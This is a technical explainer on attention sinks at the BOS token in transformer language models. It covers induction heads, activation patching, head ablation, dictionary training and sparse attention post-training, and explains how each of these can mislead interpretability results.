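An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is "A", the head attends to the earlier "B" and makes it more likely as the next token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows that attention to BOS can be useful even while a head is doing this.

They consider sequences in which the next token depends only on the previous k tokens, called the context, according to probabilities that differ from sequence to sequence. The model has to estimate these probabilities by looking at what followed the same context earlier. Counting alone fails when a context is rare, since a token that has not yet followed it would get a probability of zero. The classic remedy is to add a small number α to every count. If the context has occurred N times and token m followed it N(m) times, the estimate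 is

$$\frac{N(m)+\alpha}{N+\alpha|V|}$$

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

D'Angelo and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can compute this formula using BOS. Heads in the first layer copy the preceding tokens to each position, and a single head in the second layer compares contexts. Each matching token adds β to a context's score, so an exact match scores kβ, and the softmax weight of partial matches goes to zero as β grows. BOS gets a score of kβ + ln(α|V|), which makes its softmax term α|V| times that of one exact match. Its value is spread evenly over the vocabulary, so it adds exactly α to the count of every token.

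With five possible tokens and α = 1, BOS gets a share of 5/(N + 5). The table assumes that one token followed the context in two thirds of the earlier cases.

| Earlier occurrences of the context | Attention to BOS | Predicted probability of that token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 63% | 38% |
| 30 | 14% | 60% |
| 300 | 2% | 66% |

A 63% weight on BOS shows how little evidence the head has detected, though a reader might take it to mean that the head is mostly inactive. Removing BOS would make the prediction overconfident.

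D'Angelo and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on this task with five tokens and k = 2. When BOS was included, the models gave it a fixed term in the softmax, as in the construction, and their predictions were close to the best possible. But the researchers partly built in this result by fixing the BOS embedding at the neutral vector. When the probabilities of similar contexts were related, the models also attended to partial matches.

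The construction also depends on its positional scheme. It finds BOS through a learned bias for the longest possible distance, so it works only for the last token of a fixed-length text. A language model would have to find BOS by its key instead. In a language model, adding the same amount to every next token's score also has no effect after the final softmax, so BOS could smooth the prediction only by taking attention away from the matches.

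### Heads that rest at most positions

A head can attend mostly to the sink at some positions and do something important at others, so its average attention map mainly shows the sink. A common test for induction heads uses a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. During the first pass, an induction head has nothing to match and attends mostly to the first token. During the second pass, it attends to the token that followed the current token in the first pass. The test therefore averages only the weight on that expected token, and only over the second pass.

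Suppose a 50-token sequence appears twice after a BOS token. If a head gives BOS 90% of its attention during the first pass and 5% during the second, its average attention to BOS is 0.48. It counts as a sink head at the usual threshold of 0.3, even though it is also a nearly perfect induction head.

The study of "1+1=3, 2+2=5" prompts by Ye and colleagues contains a more complex case. They found the circuit in Gemma-2 9B by path patching, which replaces part of the model's computation with the result from another prompt and follows the effect along one route at a time. The other prompt here contained ordinary sums. Besides the four heads in the last two layers that attend to the current token and BOS throughout, the circuit has two groups of heads:

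- At the answer in each example, some heads attend to the equals sign just before it. Ye and colleagues think that they register the difference between the expected sum and the answer given.
- At the final equals sign, six other heads attend to the answers of the earlier examples and add the "+1".

With 16 examples per prompt, the model applied the "+1" in 86% of cases. When the outputs of the six heads were replaced with those from the ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

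An average map would hardly suggest that these six heads are important. A prompt with 16 examples has 101 tokens, including BOS. Even if a head attended only to earlier answers at every equals sign that follows one, it would do so at just 16 positions. If it gave BOS 90% of its attention everywhere else, its average attention to BOS would be 0.76. To see what the head does, one has to look at the rows where the task needs it, and then intervene there.

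The four late heads affect the model's prediction, but they are easy to dismiss for the opposite reason, because they attend to BOS throughout. When Ye and colleagues added these heads' outputs to a prompt in which the model had only to repeat a number x, the heads together raised the score of x and lowered that of x + 1, which opposes the effect of the other six. They may get this information from the current token, to which they also attend, so their weight on BOS is a poor guide to their role.

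BOS isn't the only attention sink in Llama 2 7B. Two heads in the equivalent circuit gave a lot of attention to the first newline in the prompt, which Ye and colleagues think may be another no-op. If so, a reader could mistake this attention for a way of keeping the examples apart, since newlines separate the examples in such prompts.

### Prompts with and without BOS

TransformerLens, the software library that García-Carrasco and colleagues used, adds a BOS token to the input by default for most models. For GPT-2, it uses the end-of-text token that separates documents in the training data. The library adds the token because, according to its documentation, heads often use the first position as a resting place, so the model loses information about the word there. The BOS token keeps a real word out of that position.

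Results from a tool that adds BOS by default may not match results from one that doesn't. Mistral-7B loses almost all its sinks without BOS, so its attention maps with and without BOS show different states of the model. Llama models keep most of their sinks without BOS, but the sink then falls on the first word of the prompt. An experiment that depends on that word, such as a name at the start of a sentence, may fail for a reason unrelated to the task.

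Adding BOS twice is an easy mistake, for example when the text already contains the token and the software adds another. In a model without absolute position vectors, two BOS tokens at the start have identical vectors in every layer, so both are sinks and they split the attention. If one BOS token got 80% of the attention, two with equal scores would get 44% each, and measuring only the first position would make the sink seem weaker.

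Prompts that consist of one repeated token have no sink in rotary, ALiBi and NoPE models, so the attention weights show only how a head's scores depend on distance. Such prompts can be a useful probe if the tool does not automatically add BOS, because one different token at the start can bring the sink back.

| Situation | Learned absolute (GPT-2) | Rotary | ALiBi | NoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No BOS | sink on the first word | the same in Llama; sink mostly gone in Mistral | sink on the first word | sink on the first word |
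| BOS twice | position vectors still differ | two equal sinks | two sinks, the nearer one slightly favoured | two equal sinks |
| One token repeated | sink remains | no sink | no sink, nearest tokens favoured | no sink, even attention |
| Resting place late in a long text | first token | first token, if the key uses slow pairs | first token only in heads with flat slopes | first token |

The entries for two BOS tokens, and those for long texts in the last row, follow from how each scheme works, and nobody seems to have tested them systematically. The last row matters for anyone studying an ALiBi model, because a head with a steep slope, when it uses a nearby token as a sink, has an attention map like that of a head with a local function.

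### Patching between two prompts

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies an internal vector from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the vector matters for the difference between the prompts.

When both prompts start with BOS, the vector at the first position is the same in both runs. Ruscio and colleagues tested eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B and found a standard deviation of exactly zero at every layer they measured. Patching the first position therefore changes nothing, even if the sink is essential to the model.

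If the prompts start with different words and have no BOS, a head that attends mostly to the first position can give different outputs in the two runs. Patching it then transfers some information about the first word, even if the head plays no role in the task. The results from Qwen make this a practical concern in rotary models. The effect should be smaller in GPT-2, where the position vector largely determines the sink, but its size there is uncertain. Using the same first token in both prompts avoids the problem. The prompts with ordinary and shifted sums do this because they differ only in the answers.

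Copying a vector from the first position to a later one also copies its massive activations, so the later token may become a sink in all subsequent layers. In GPT-2, the copy includes the position vector as well.

### Removing a head or an edge

A query's attention to the sink can be removed before or after the softmax, and the two methods can have very different effects. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, setting the sink's weight to zero after the softmax removes a vector of length 0.08. Setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax gives the word all the attention and raises its contribution from 0.4 to 2. The first method tests what the sink contributes, while the second mostly tests what happens when the head can no longer stay nearly inactive by attending to the sink.

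Researchers remove a whole head by replacing its output with zero or with its average. If the head attends to a sink when inactive, and the sink's value vector is large and constant, replacing the output with zero removes a constant that later layers may depend on. The resulting damage may be mistaken for evidence that the head does something useful. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant. If the head is inactive at nearly every position, its average over all positions is close to its inactive output, so the average is a reasonable model of the head when it is off.

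But an average can also keep a signal that the researcher wants to remove. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing every head outside it with its average over the 800 prompts, and found that eight of GPT-2's 144 heads were enough to reach the full model's performance. All the prompts have the same layout, so if the researchers averaged each position separately, as is usual with such prompts, the average still contains each position's typical weight on BOS. The replaced heads could then still supply the position signal. Replacing them with zero, or with an average over all positions, would show whether the eight heads suffice without that signal.

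Ye and colleagues repeated their test of the six heads using two other replacements: zeros, and the average output at the final equals sign of ordinary sums. Both gave the same result as their original method. This agreement is good evidence because each replacement treats the sink's constant differently.

### Averages and dictionaries

The first position can also dominate statistics that don't involve attention. Ruscio and colleagues found that in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the vector at the first position has a length of about 593, roughly 14 times that of ordinary tokens. Its squared length is therefore about 196 times as large, and it accounts for 76% of the total squared length in a text of 64 tokens and 16% in a text of 1,024 tokens.

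This is a problem for dictionary training, which trains a second network to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a small number of learned directions. The training usually minimises squared error. On 64-token texts, a dictionary that rebuilt the first vector perfectly and output zero everywhere else would account for three quarters of the squared length. Leaving the first position out of training and evaluation avoids this. For a dictionary that rebuilds the outputs of feed-forward blocks, the distortion should be worst in the few blocks that create or cancel the massive activations.

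Leaving out the first position does no harm when it holds BOS, but otherwise it also discards a real word from every text. In models such as Llama 2, the first full stop or newline can also have massive activations, so filtering by vector norm works better than filtering by position. In GPT-2, the first position vector makes the sink easy to locate. Filtering by position is also reliable in most rotary models, as long as the prompt doesn't start with repeated tokens.

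### Retraining a model to attend less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, tried to make attention maps easier to read. They took trained models and trained them further with a gate for every query-key pair. The gate multiplies the softmax weight by one when open and zero when closed, and it opens with probability equal to the sigmoid of the query-key product. Training reduces the expected number of open gates as long as the prediction loss stays at a chosen target.

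They retrained the smallest GPT-2 on texts of 64 tokens and OLMo-7B on texts of 512.

| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Gates open after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets, so perplexity rose by about 2% in GPT-2 and 4% in OLMo. With 0.22% of its gates open, a GPT-2 head has only about five open gates in a 64-token text (nine if the count includes the pairs that the causal mask blocks), so it moves no information at most positions.

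The sink on BOS almost disappeared in the retrained model. In the original GPT-2, attention to BOS rises after the early layers and stays high. In the retrained model, it occurs mainly in the first three layers, then drops sharply, and is close to zero from the sixth layer on. This fits the no-op account, because a head with closed gates can output zero without putting its attention on BOS.

However, BOS may still affect the output, because the gate acts after the softmax and the score of BOS remains in the denominator even when its gate is closed. In the earlier example, closing the gate on the sink would leave the word with a weight of 0.2. The map would show no attention to BOS, although BOS would still have reduced the word's weight to a fifth of its value without BOS. Comparing the weights before and after the gate would show whether the retrained model still uses BOS in this way.

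The retrained models had much smaller circuits. On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 9 heads to explain 90% of the retrained GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across their tasks, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens. For each model, they tried replacing the removed parts with zero and with the average, and reported the smaller circuit. This favours small circuits in both models, so the ratios are more reliable than the absolute sizes.

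Retraining also changes what the model does internally. On two tasks, the most important heads of the original and the retrained GPT-2 overlapped by 40% to 50%. For individual connections the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% between randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues attribute this to their method, which aims to simplify the model's computation rather than preserve it. A circuit in the retrained model is therefore weak evidence about how the original GPT-2 solves the same task.
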